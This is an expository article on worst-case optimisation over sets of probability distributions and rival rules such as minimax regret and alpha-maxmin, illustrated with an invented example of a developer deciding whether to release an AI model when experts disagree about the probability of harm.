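# Choosing actions on AI risk when experts disagree about the probabilities: worst-case optimisation over sets of distributions

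## The decision problem when probabilities are uncertain

Worst-case optimisation over sets of probability distributions is a method for choosing an action when nobody knows with confidence how probable the outcomes are. The decision maker collects the probability distributions that seem defensible, calculates the expected result of each action under every one of them, and chooses the action whose worst expected result is least bad. The method developed in statistics, economics and operations research. In 1958, Herbert Scarf used an early form to decide how many newspapers a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, according to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey of the field, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024).

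Developers deciding whether to release an advanced AI model, and regulators deciding whether to allow it, face a similar problem. They have no long record of comparable releases from which to estimate how often serious harm follows, and they must decide even though experts disagree about the probability. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that when a survey asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably permanent, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

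### States, actions and losses

Decision theorists break a choice like this into a few parts. The *states* are the ways the world might be that affect the result and that the decision maker does not control. The *actions* are the options. A *loss* is a number for how bad it is to have taken a given action in a given state. A *probability distribution* gives every state a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The *expected loss* of an action is then the average of its losses, each weighted by the probability of its state:

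expected loss of action a under distribution P = sum over all states s of P(s) × loss(a, s)

If the decision maker trusts a single distribution, the textbook advice is to take the action with the lowest expected loss. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic defence of this rule in 1954. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency conditions chooses as if they were using one probability distribution and one scale of value.

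An invented example shows the calculation. A developer has finished a model and can release it, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. There are two possible states: the model would cause serious harm once people could use it, or it would not. The harmful state has probability p. Losses are in arbitrary units.

| Action | Loss without serious harm | Loss with serious harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
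| Release | 0 | 1000 | 1000p |
| Release with safeguards | 10 | 310 | 10 + 300p |
| Hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Holding back gives a loss of 40 in both states, because the developer gives up the model's benefits whether or not the model is dangerous. Safeguards add an upfront loss of 10 and reduce the damage from 1000 to 300.

The best action depends only on p. Release and safeguards tie when 1000p = 10 + 300p, which gives p = 10/700, or about 1.4%. Safeguards and holding back tie when 10 + 300p = 40, which gives p = 10%. So plain release is best below about 1.4%, safeguards are best from there up to 10%, and holding back is best above 10%. (Release and holding back tie at 4%, but safeguards have an expected loss of only 22 there, so that crossing never decides anything.)

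This example makes a large simplification by assuming that p is the same for every action and that the safeguards reduce only the damage. Real safeguards would presumably also make harm less likely. If they halved the probability, their expected loss would be 10 + 150p, and they would be the best action for p between about 1.2% and 20%. The developer would then also need to judge how well the safeguards work, and experts could disagree about that too. The example also fixes the losses, which many people would dispute, so that all of the disagreement is about p and is easier to study.

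### Five experts and their average

The developer asks five experts for p. They answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%.

| Expert | Answer | Release | Safeguards | Hold back | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 10.3 | 40 | Release |
| 2 | 1% | 10 | 13 | 40 | Release |
| 3 | 2% | 20 | 16 | 40 | Safeguards |
| 4 | 5% | 50 | 25 | 40 | Safeguards |
| 5 | 20% | 200 | 70 | 40 | Hold back |

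Each of the three actions has at least one expert who recommends it. The size of a disagreement matters less here than whether a threshold between actions lies within it. Experts 3 and 4 recommend the same action even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 2.5. Experts 2 and 3 are only one percentage point apart, but they recommend different actions because the 1.4% threshold lies between their probabilities.

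A natural next step is to average the probabilities, which gives 5.62%. At that probability, the expected loss is 56.2 for release, 26.86 for release with safeguards and 40 for holding back, so the developer releases with safeguards.

Statisticians call a weighted average of experts' distributions a *linear pool*. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) gives two defences of it that go beyond convenience. One assumes that exactly one expert has the true probability and treats each weight as the chance that it is this expert. Equal weights then give each of the five experts a one-in-five chance of being right. A developer who believes this can average the probabilities without changing the expected loss, because expected loss is linear in p. Averaging the five release figures in the table (1, 10, 20, 50 and 200) also gives 56.2.

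The other defence starts from unanimity. Suppose the developer wants to rank one action at least as high as another whenever all the experts, sharing one scale of value, do so. For this to hold for every pair of actions and every scale of value, the developer's distribution must be a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Neither defence gives the developer a way to choose the weights, and in this example the weights determine the action. Equal weights on the three lowest answers and none on the others give an average of 1.03%, so the developer releases. Half the weight on expert 5 and an eighth on each of the rest gives 11.0%, so the developer holds back. The developer can't rely on unanimity either, because the five experts disagree about how to rank every pair of the three actions.

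Averaging the experts' probabilities also hides how much they disagree. In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2009) give the example of a company that, before investing in a ski resort, asks two climate experts how often winters will be snowy. The average is 1/2 whether both experts answer 1/2 or one answers 1/4 and the other 3/4.

The developer's average also hides the disagreement among the experts. If all five had answered 5.62%, the average and the developer's choice would be the same, but every expert would put the expected loss from choosing safeguards at 26.86. On the actual panel, the experts' figures for that loss range from 10.3 to 70, and expert 5 thinks holding back would be better by 30. Expert 5 alone contributes 4 of the 5.62 percentage points in the average.

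Gajdos and Vergnaud cite experiments suggesting that decision makers care about the difference. In another situation in their example, both experts give the same vague answer, "between 1/4 and 3/4". Laure Cabantous found in 2007, in a very similar set-up, that professional actuaries preferred this shared vagueness to two conflicting precise answers. There were few such studies at the time, and what people prefer is weak evidence about what they ought to prefer. But the studies do suggest that people using a summary of expert opinion would want to know whether the experts' answers conflicted.

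A committed Bayesian (someone who represents all uncertainty by a single probability distribution) can reply that the developer should think harder about the weights and then average. Crès and colleagues describe a decision maker who wonders why she should be so sure that one probability is correct when the experts cannot agree on it, and who thinks it may be safer to allow for several.

### Risk and ambiguity

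Decision theorists distinguish *risk*, where the decision maker knows the probabilities, as with a fair die, from *ambiguity*, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues trace the distinction to John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who both wrote about it in 1921. The best-known argument that it matters for choice is in Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes bets for which many sensible people choose in a way that no probabilities can explain.

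The simpler version uses two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black. You choose an urn to draw from and win $100 if you draw a red ball. Most of the people Ellsberg asked chose Urn II. When he changed the winning colour to black, most of them chose Urn II again.

No probability of red in Urn I is consistent with both choices these people make. Their first choice implies that the probability of red is below 1/2, since otherwise Urn I would be at least as good a bet. Their second choice likewise implies that the probability of black in Urn I is below 1/2. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to one, which is impossible if both are below 1/2.

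Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for these choices, because Ellsberg's respondents included some of the leading decision theorists and economists of the time, and they had time to reconsider. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, chose consistently with Savage's conditions. Others, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him, kept their choices even after seeing that they violated the conditions. A minority preferred the unknown urn both times, which is also inconsistent with any single probability, and Ellsberg thought them no less reasonable. Ellsberg did not run a controlled experiment, but Kuhn and colleagues report that later studies have found the majority pattern, now known as *ambiguity aversion*, in insurance, financial markets and elsewhere.

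A decent argument that the majority are making a mistake is that nothing favours red over black in Urn I, so each has probability 1/2 and the two urns are equally good. This argument helps the developer much less, because no similar symmetry picks out a probability between 0.1% and 20%. "Serious harm follows" and "no serious harm follows" are not interchangeable in the way the two colours are, and nobody on the panel thinks they are equally likely.

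### The ambiguity set

A decision maker who doesn't know enough to justify a single probability distribution can keep several. An *ambiguity set* is the set of all distributions that the decision maker treats as possible. It has one member for Urn II and 101 for Urn I, one for each number of red balls from 0 to 100. In the release example, p determines the whole distribution, so an ambiguity set is a set of values of p. It might contain only the experts' five answers, or every value from 0.1% to 20%.

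An ambiguity set can be precise about one probability and vague about another. Ellsberg's other urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Every distribution in its ambiguity set gives red a probability of 1/3, but the probability of black can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, with yellow making up the remainder. An AI developer could easily be in this position, with good test data on how often a safeguard fails and almost none on how often anyone will try to get around it.

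The distributions in an ambiguity set have no weights, which separates this approach from averaging. If the developer assigns a probability to each distribution, the set reduces to a single weighted average and the problem is again one of expected loss. Keeping a set therefore means declining to say how likely each distribution is, which critics of the approach find hard to accept.

The set's effect on the decision depends on its size. If it contains only one distribution, the decision rule reduces to the textbook one. If it contains every possible distribution, including the one that makes harm certain, each action's worst expected loss is its largest loss: 1000 for release, 310 for safeguards and 40 for holding back. The developer would then hold the model back whatever the experts had answered, even if all five had said one in a billion. Kuhn and colleagues describe a related method, robust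 optimisation, which ignores probabilities and considers only the worst outcome, and note that it can be too conservative for practical use. Ambiguity sets are an attempt at a middle ground between relying on a single distribution and ignoring probabilities.

If the set contains all values from 0.1% to 20%, release now has an expected loss between 1 and 200, safeguards between 10.3 and 70, and holding back exactly 40. The developer now has to compare three overlapping ranges instead of the three numbers the average gave. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, suggests that when expert judgements vary it may be best to leave them uncombined and analyse separately how each affects the assessment. That is good advice for understanding the problem, and the table of five experts is set out this way, but the developer can take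 only one action. The developer therefore needs a rule for choosing between the actions, and the worst-case rule uses only the upper end of each range.

A full analysis has five steps:

1. **Question the experts.** They need to be answering the same question, which means settling what counts as serious harm and over what period. It also helps to know how firmly each of them holds the answer. An expert who says 2% and would be astonished by 3% is telling the developer something different from one who says 2% and shrugs.
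2. **Build the set.** The five answers could become five points, the whole interval between the lowest and the highest, or something narrower in which a lone high answer has less pull.
3. **Choose a rule.** The worst-case rule is one candidate among several, and different rules can pick different actions from the same set.
4. **Solve.** With three actions and one unknown probability this is arithmetic. With thousands of states, or actions that vary continuously (how many users get access, say), finding the worst distribution is an optimisation problem in its own right.
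5. **Test the result.** The developer changes the set and checks whether the chosen action changes with it. Without expert 5 the highest answer on the panel is 5%, and no remaining expert recommends holding back.

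## The worst-case rule and the case for it

The worst-case rule reduces each action's range of expected losses to its upper end, and the decision maker then takes the action whose upper end is lowest. For an ambiguity set C:

worst-case expected loss of action a = maximum over all P in C of [sum over all states s of P(s) × loss(a, s)]

Economists usually write the rule in gains. If the utility of a result is minus its loss, the highest expected loss becomes the lowest expected utility, and the decision maker takes the action whose lowest expected utility is highest:

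choose a to maximise: minimum over all P in C of [sum over all states s of P(s) × utility(a, s)]

Hence the name *maxmin expected utility*.

In the release example, the set contains every p from 0.1% to 20%, and the highest expected losses are 200 for release, 70 for safeguards and 40 for holding back. The developer therefore holds the model back, although averaging the experts' answers favoured safeguards. Each expected loss is linear in p, so its maximum is always at one end of the range.

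Both ways of releasing do worst at 20%, so the developer chooses as if expert 5 were right. The rule doesn't always reduce to following one expert, because different actions can have different worst distributions. Suppose the developer could also warn other companies off the design, at a loss of 60 if the model is harmless and 20 if it is dangerous. This action does worst at p = 0.1%, where its expected loss is 59.96. The developer would then be comparing a loss calculated at 0.1% with losses calculated at 20%, although no single expert believes both probabilities.

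### Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem

The main defence of the worst-case rule has the same form as Savage's defence of expected loss. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy conditions slightly different from Savage's chooses as if applying the rule to some set of distributions.

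In this setting, an action gives a lottery with known odds in each state, so two actions can be mixed. In a half-and-half mix, a fair coin decides which of the two actions' results the person gets in each state.

Four of the six axioms are familiar from ordinary expected utility:

- The person can rank any two actions, and the rankings are transitive.
- If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mix of f and h is still better than g, and some other mix of them is worse than g (continuity).
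- An action that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall (monotonicity).
- The person is not indifferent between all actions (non-degeneracy).

The other two are *uncertainty aversion* and *certainty independence*, which bets on Ellsberg's urns can illustrate. Suppose a gambler thinks that Urn I, whose mixture is unknown, holds between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100. Every bet has the same prize, so only the chance of winning matters. A bet on red from Urn I has a worst-case chance of 40%, and so does a bet on black. A bet on red from Urn II, which is half red and half black, has a chance of exactly 50%.

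Uncertainty aversion means that someone who is indifferent between two actions likes any mix of them at least as much as either one. The gambler is indifferent between red and black from Urn I. If she tosses a coin to choose her colour, her chance of winning is 50% however many red balls there are, because every missing red ball is an extra black one. Her worst-case chance of winning therefore rises from 40% to 50%. Someone who was sure that each colour had probability 1/2 would gain nothing from the coin. *Decision-making under risk* (2023), which restates the axioms for plain sums of money, describes the intuition as smoothing payoffs across states.

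Under certainty independence, mixing two actions with the same constant action in the same proportions doesn't change their ranking. A *constant* action gives the same result in every state. The gambler prefers red from Urn II to red from Urn I. Suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads her bet goes ahead, and on tails she gets a ticket with a known 30% chance of the prize. Her worst-case chances become 40% with Urn II and 35% with Urn I, so she still prefers Urn II.

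The standard independence axiom is stronger because it requires the ranking to survive mixing with *any* third action. If we replace the 30% ticket with a bet on black from Urn I, mixing that bet with red from Urn I gives a sure 50%, while mixing it with red from Urn II gives only 45% in the worst case, so the gambler's preference reverses. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the standard axiom doesn't account for this kind of hedging. The weaker axiom allows for hedging because it only covers mixing with constant actions, which can't hedge anything.

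The theorem is an equivalence. Preferences satisfy all the axioms except non-degeneracy if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex, non-empty set C of distributions such that f is at least as good as g exactly when

minimum over P in C of the expected u of f ≥ minimum over P in C of the expected u of g

Adding non-degeneracy makes C unique. The utility function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

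The proof starts by assigning each action a value, the utility of the constant action that the person finds equally good. Certainty independence implies that if an action's utility doubles in every state, its value doubles, and if its utility rises by 5 in every state, its value rises by 5. Uncertainty aversion implies that the value of a half-and-half mix of two actions is at least the average of their values. Gilboa and Schmeidler then show that any valuation with these properties, plus monotonicity, is the minimum of a collection of weighted averages of utility over the states. The weights in each average form a probability distribution, and these distributions generate C.

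### What the theorem leaves open

Since C is unique, an observer could in principle work it out from someone's choices. If the gambler is indifferent between a bet on red from Urn I and a known 40% chance of winning, and the same is true for a bet on black, her set runs from 40 to 60 red balls.

The observer still wouldn't know where the set came from. Somebody reliable may have told the decision maker that there were between 40 and 60 red balls, or she may know nothing about the urn and be only moderately cautious. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008) make this point about the theorem in *Attitude toward imprecise information*. The model doesn't include the decision maker's information, so it gives no grounds for identifying C with what she has been told. The theorem therefore gives the developer no reason to put the experts' range, or anything else the experts said, into the ambiguity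 set.

Gilboa and Schmeidler allow C to be interpreted either as a person's beliefs, which extends the Bayesian picture, or as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem. On the second interpretation, their axioms imply the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for cases where a prior distribution doesn't exist or the experimenter doesn't know it. The developer's use of the rule is closer to Wald's, because the developer starts with the set and uses it to choose an action.

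The theorem also doesn't show that a rational person must obey the axioms. Certainty independence looks doubtful when the mix contains very little of the uncertain action. Suppose the gambler prefers a known 45% chance to a bet on Urn I. If there were only a one-in-a-thousand chance of either going ahead, she might stop worrying about the unknown mixture, treat her chance of winning as 50%, and switch to Urn I, which certainty independence forbids. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini weakened the axiom in 2006 for this reason, since such mixes carry almost no ambiguity. Their version requires preferences to stay the same when the constant in the mix changes, but only if the proportions stay fixed. It yields a broader family of rules that includes maxmin.

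Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) make a more general attack in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's majority choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as caring about irrelevant sunk costs or avoiding information. The charge about avoiding information is awkward for a developer who is waiting for test results (see the section on new evidence). Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that the literature has not shown these choices to be rational, but still thinks ambiguity calls for a special response. Nehring proposes aiming for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and accepting that robust choices depend on context and can break the usual consistency conditions. If Nehring is right, a cautious rule should not be defended with a list of consistency axioms.

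One could also reject the first axiom and accept that some actions can't be ranked. The developer might then rank one action above another only when it is better under every distribution in the set. On the five-expert panel this leaves all three actions unranked, and the developer still has to choose one. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2008), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, connect this approach to the worst-case rule. They call a decision objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Under their axioms, the same set of distributions determines both, the first through unanimity and the second through the worst-case rule. So the developer can't prove to expert 1 that holding back is right, but can defend it as a choice that expert 1 can't prove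 wrong. The theorem probably can't give a regulator more than this modest defence.

### The same quantity in other fields

Researchers in *imprecise probability* describe uncertainty with a credal set and calculate the *upper expectation* of a quantity, meaning its highest expected value under any distribution in the set. In the release example, the upper probability of serious harm is 20% and the upper expectation of the loss from safeguards is 70. This is the worst-case expected loss under another name. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, write the identity out. For a set M of distributions,

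upper expectation of the loss = supremum over Q in M of the expected loss under Q

and the right-hand side is what distributionally robust optimisation minimises. (The supremum is the maximum whenever some distribution attains it, as here.)

The identity follows almost immediately from the definitions, but it lets researchers in each field use the other's sets and algorithms. Chen and colleagues take a type of credal set that statisticians have studied since the 1960s and turn it into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. They test this approach on inventory control, house prices and text classification.

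A third version comes from finance, where banks and investors use *risk measures* to summarise an uncertain loss in one number. According to Kuhn and colleagues, any risk measure that satisfies a standard list of conditions called coherence, and a technical continuity condition, equals a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions. None of this gives the developer another reason to adopt the rule, because people in each field still have to justify the set they use.

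### Does the most pessimistic expert decide?

In the release example, the developer would still hold the model back if experts 2, 3 and 4 had all answered 0.1%, because expert 5's answer alone determines the worst case.

Economists made a related complaint about the maximin rule in John Rawls's theory of justice, saying that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow it. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) considers this complaint as it applies to regulation, including the regulation of AI. Sunstein replies that the complaint presupposes probabilities, while the rule is meant for cases where there are none. But he concedes that the complaint could succeed under what he calls "bounded uncertainty", where the probability lies within a known range. For example, if a terrible outcome has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator following maximin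 might have to eliminate it at any cost.

Sunstein's maximin differs from this section's worst-case rule, as his example shows. It compares the worst *outcomes*, as robust optimisation does, so the developer would hold back at any probability. The worst-case rule compares expected losses under the worst *distribution*. At a probability of 0.05%, the expected losses are 0.5 for release, 10.15 for safeguards and 40 for holding back, so the developer would release.

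The same difference means that some formal results about precaution don't apply to the rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) considers a principle that rules out whichever of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe. It proves that, even when many probabilities can't be compared, this principle conflicts with the idea that making a bad outcome less likely is an improvement, other things equal. A developer who releases at 0.05% isn't following that principle.

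The range from 0.1% to 20% is also bounded uncertainty, however, and here one expert's estimate determines the choice. The best reply is that the developer chose to include the 20% estimate in the set. Sunstein reports the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's condition that only credible threats should count, and whether 20% is credible depends on expert 5's reasons. A later section covers ways to build a smaller set. The rule also takes into account the loss from holding back. If that loss were 80 instead of 40, the developer would release with safeguards, where the worst-case loss is 70.

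Whether the rule is sensible here depends on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what following the rule gives up. Sunstein recommends asking both questions, building on Rawls, who thought maximin most plausible when the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum and the alternatives could turn out unacceptably badly. Holding back reduces the developer's worst-case loss from 70 to 40. But if p is really 0.1%, the developer loses 40 by holding back and would have lost only 1 by releasing. That sacrifice isn't trivial. Sunstein thinks the sacrifice wouldn't be trivial for AI generally either, since eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

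Sunstein says that two earlier applications of the argument now look badly out of date, although he accepts much of their general reasoning. The social theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner applied similar reasoning to genetically modified crops in 2006.

Farber (2022) raises a similar worry in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*. Farber criticises the US government's 2003 guidance to its agencies, which told them to present several scenarios when they couldn't estimate probabilities but said little about how to construct or use the scenarios. Runaway AI is one of Farber's examples of a catastrophe with no precedent from which to estimate a probability. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", particularly where precaution is expensive, and prefers to judge actions by a weighted average of their worst and best expected results, one of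 the rival rules in the next section.

Yet Farber also gives a good argument for caution. If two models have completely different implications, that suggests nobody understands the situation, and the truth may differ from both models in some unknown way. The same could be said of a panel whose answers differ by a factor of 200. Their disagreement is evidence that at least some of their methods don't work, and the right probability might lie outside their range, so a set that stops at 20% could be too small.

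### Does it matter how plausible each distribution is?

Once 2% and 20% are both in the ambiguity set, the worst-case rule selects the same action even if the developer finds 2% much more believable than 20%.

The judgement isn't needed when the same action is best across the whole range of probabilities. If the experts' answers had run from 12% to 20%, holding back would have been best throughout, however plausible each probability was. Sunstein recommends this check, called *breakeven analysis*, whenever uncertainty is bounded. It doesn't help with the actual panel, because the experts' range crosses both thresholds at which the best action changes.

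Sunstein also notes that regulators can sometimes assign probabilities to the probabilities. A developer who can do this with some confidence probably should, and then doesn't need the worst-case rule. But the numbers are hard to get, as Farber points out about a well-known rule, due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, that weights each distribution by how likely it is to be correct. The rule suits decision makers who know all the candidate models and are unsure only which is correct. Under deeper uncertainty, there may be no basis for the weights. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI produces horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer.

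Sunstein calls it arbitrary to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, and the release example shows why. Two weightings that both sound neutral lead to different actions. Equal weight on the five experts led to releasing with safeguards. Equal weight on every value from 0.1% to 20% gives an average of 10.05%. Releasing with safeguards then has an expected loss of 40.15, against 40 for holding back, so the developer holds back.

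The objection still has some force. A distribution can determine the decision if it barely qualifies for the set, but has no influence if it barely misses. A developer who gives expert 5 a one-in-fifty chance of being right can use that judgement only to decide whether to keep the 20% answer or discard it.

### Wide ignorance or strong caution?

A large ambiguity set could mean that the decision maker knows very little, or that they know a fair amount and are very cautious. *Market Making with Model Uncertainty* (Roh and Ye, 2015) uses the rule to design a trading platform, with one number controlling the set's size. It describes a high value both as strong aversion to ambiguity and as greater uncertainty about the world. The difference may not matter to a trader setting a parameter, but a regulator who holds back an AI model should be able to say whether the reason is a lack of evidence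 or a policy of caution, because more research could fix only the first.

Gajdos and colleagues separate the two by starting with the set of distributions that fits the available information and deriving from it the set that the decision maker actually uses. In the simplest version of their model, the decision maker shrinks the information set towards its centre. A number ε between 0 and 1 measures caution. In terms of losses, each action gets the score

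ε × worst-case expected loss over the information set + (1 − ε) × expected loss at the centre

With ε = 1 this is the worst-case rule applied to everything the information allows. With ε = 0 it is ordinary expected loss.

Suppose a developer's information is that p lies between 0.1% and 20%, and its ε is 0.5. Shrinking this range halfway towards its centre, 10.05%, leaves 5.075% to 15.025%. A second developer, with a better-informed panel, starts with exactly this narrower range and has an ε of 1. The two will make the same choice in every decision that depends on p, although the first knows less and the second is more cautious. Writing down the information set and ε separately shows this difference, which their choices would never reveal.

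With the panel's actual estimates, ε doesn't affect the decision, because even the centre of the range is slightly above the 10% threshold for holding back. If expert 5 had said 16%, the centre would be 8.05%, and the developer would release with safeguards for ε below about 0.25 and hold back above that.

Gajdos and colleagues take the information set as given, so the developer still has to decide how to turn the experts' five answers into a set. The answers don't determine ε either. Farber says that choosing a similar weight between pessimism and optimism is a value judgement, and that elected or appointed officials should make it openly instead of leaving it hidden in technical analysis.

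## Other rules for choosing from the same set

Under the worst-case rule, the developer holds the model back. With the same range of probabilities, 0.1% to 20%, other rules can justify any of the three actions, depending on which rule the developer follows.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report a near-consensus among decision theorists that a decision maker should discard dominated actions, meaning those for which some alternative does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. They think that choosing among the remaining actions is fundamentally difficult and that no single way of doing it is best.

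### Maximality

*Maximality* applies a similar test to the ambiguity set and then stops. It rules out an action a only if there is a single alternative b such that

expected loss of b under P < expected loss of a under P, for every P in C

Since the five experts disagree about how to rank every pair of actions in the release example, maximality permits all three.

A stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an action only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. The three actions pass this test too, because each has an expert who recommends it. The two rules differ over mediocre compromises. Suppose the only available safeguards were worse, with a loss of 30 if the model is harmless and 530 if it is dangerous, for an expected loss of 30 + 500p. They beat holding back when p is below 2% and plain release when p is above 6%, so the less strict rule permits them. E-admissibility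 excludes them, because at every p at least one of the alternatives is better.

Maximality does not rule out these bad safeguards because it compares actions two at a time. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast it with E-admissibility and the worst-case rule in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, and Troffaes (2018) uses a small numerical example in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* to show how such rules can select different actions. Maximality would rule out the bad safeguards if the developer were willing to toss a coin between releasing and holding back, because the coin toss has an expected loss of 20 + 500p, which is 10 lower than theirs at every p.

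Maximality is attractive because it rules out an option only when the whole set supports doing so, but it often doesn't settle which option to choose. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, also object that both rules give individual distributions too much influence. Here, plain release stays permissible because it does best at probabilities below 1.4%, however badly it does over the rest of the range.

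### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret*, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each action with the best that the developer could have done. For a distribution P,

regret of a under P = expected loss of a under P − lowest expected loss of any available action under P

and the rule chooses the action whose largest regret over the set is smallest. In the release example, the largest regret is always at one end of the range, because each action's regret is the highest of several straight lines in p.

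| Action | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Release with safeguards | 9.3 | 30 | 30 |
| Hold back | 39 | 0 | 39 |

The developer therefore releases with safeguards. Holding back looks worse than under the worst-case rule because almost all of its loss of 40 is avoidable if the model is nearly certain to be harmless. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes maximum regret as a measure of how much worse a decision is because the truth is unknown.

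The economist Charles Manski gives an example of the difference in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024). A planner chooses between a status quo, whose average welfare is known, and a new policy. Each person's welfare runs from 0 to 1. The planner's only evidence about the new policy is a vote in which everyone backs whichever policy is better for them.

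Suppose everyone has a welfare of 0.4 now and 99% vote for the change. In the worst case, the supporters gain almost nothing and the opponents fall to 0, which gives an average of 0.396. A planner using maximin therefore keeps the status quo, and would do so if anyone at all opposed the change, because the new policy's worst case would be below the present average. A planner using minimax regret compares a possible loss of 0.004 from switching with a possible gain of 0.594, and switches.

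Manski proves that minimax regret adopts the new policy whenever its share of the vote exceeds the average welfare of the status quo. The rule can therefore reject a policy with majority support or adopt one without it. If present welfare is 0.4, for example, a policy that only 45% of people support would pass.

Holding back serves as the status quo in the release example because its loss is 40 at every p. Under the worst-case rule, an action with a known loss beats any action whose expected loss could be higher, no matter how much of the range gives a lower one. Holding back is therefore the worst-case choice once the top of the range passes 10%, but it is the minimax regret choice only once the top passes 23%.

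*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls maximin "intentionally ultra-conservative" and prefers minimax regret for choosing medical treatments from trial data. In common settings, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result in the trial. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to climate policy. It calculates how far each policy falls short of the best one under each model, then chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

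The climate study also tries minimising average regret instead of maximum regret. This ranks actions in the same order as average loss. The loss of the best action under each model doesn't depend on which action the decision maker takes, so subtracting it lowers every action's average by the same amount. On the five-expert panel, with equal weights, minimising average regret would give the same answer as the linear pool.

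The main objection to minimax regret is that the choice between two actions can depend on a third that nobody takes. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this violation of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* as well known. In the release example, it happens if a regulator bans release without safeguards, which the developer wouldn't have chosen anyway. The best remaining option at 0.1% is release with safeguards, so the lowest expected loss there rises from 1 to 10.3, and the largest regret from holding back falls from 39 to 29.7. The largest regret from releasing with safeguards is still 30, so the developer now withholds a model that it would otherwise have released with safeguards. The margin is tiny and the numbers are invented, but a regulator would still want to know that a ban can have this effect under minimax regret.

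Minimax regret also tends to favour a mix of actions when one is possible. Manski shows that if a planner can give different treatments to different people, minimax regret gives some people each treatment, while maximin still gives everyone the same one. Under his formula, the developer would give about half of its users access with safeguards after the ban, which cuts the largest regret from about 30 to about 15. This assumes that the damage is proportional to the number of users, which is probably false for a model that one malicious user could use to cause a catastrophe.

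### Weighting the worst and best cases

The weighted average of worst and best expected results that Farber prefers is called *alpha-maxmin*. It scores each action as

α × worst-case expected loss + (1 − α) × best-case expected loss

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures pessimism. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, trace the idea to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, and its use with sets of distributions to work in the early 2000s. With α = 1 it is the worst-case rule.

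Release scores 1 + 199α, safeguards score 10.3 + 59.7α and holding back scores 40. Release is best when α is below about 0.07, safeguards from there to about 0.50, and holding back above that. Since release and safeguards both get worse as p rises, choosing α here amounts to choosing a single probability between 0.1% and 20%. At α = 0.5 that probability is 10.05%, the middle of the range.

*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) adopts alpha-maxmin because the rule works directly on an ambiguity set, without weights on the distributions or a penalty for each one. Bardier and his co-authors give a deeper defence, which starts with a cautious decision maker who ranks one action above another only if it is at least as good in both the worst case and the best case. On the panel's range, this leaves all three actions unranked, because any action with a better worst case than another also has a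 worse best case. Bardier and his co-authors prove that if the decision maker has to complete the ranking while keeping all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except uncertainty aversion, the result must be alpha-maxmin with one fixed α.

That argument doesn't establish what α should be. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) estimates α from an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets, one with a known chance of paying out and two with unknown chances. The best-fitting α was usually just above one half, which suggests mild ambiguity aversion. But this kind of model was the better fit for only 43% of the subjects, while a model with a single probability distribution was better for 45%, and Dembo and her co-authors warn against using any one model for everybody. An α of about one half would give the developer little guidance anyway, because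 the switch from safeguards to holding back comes at 0.497.

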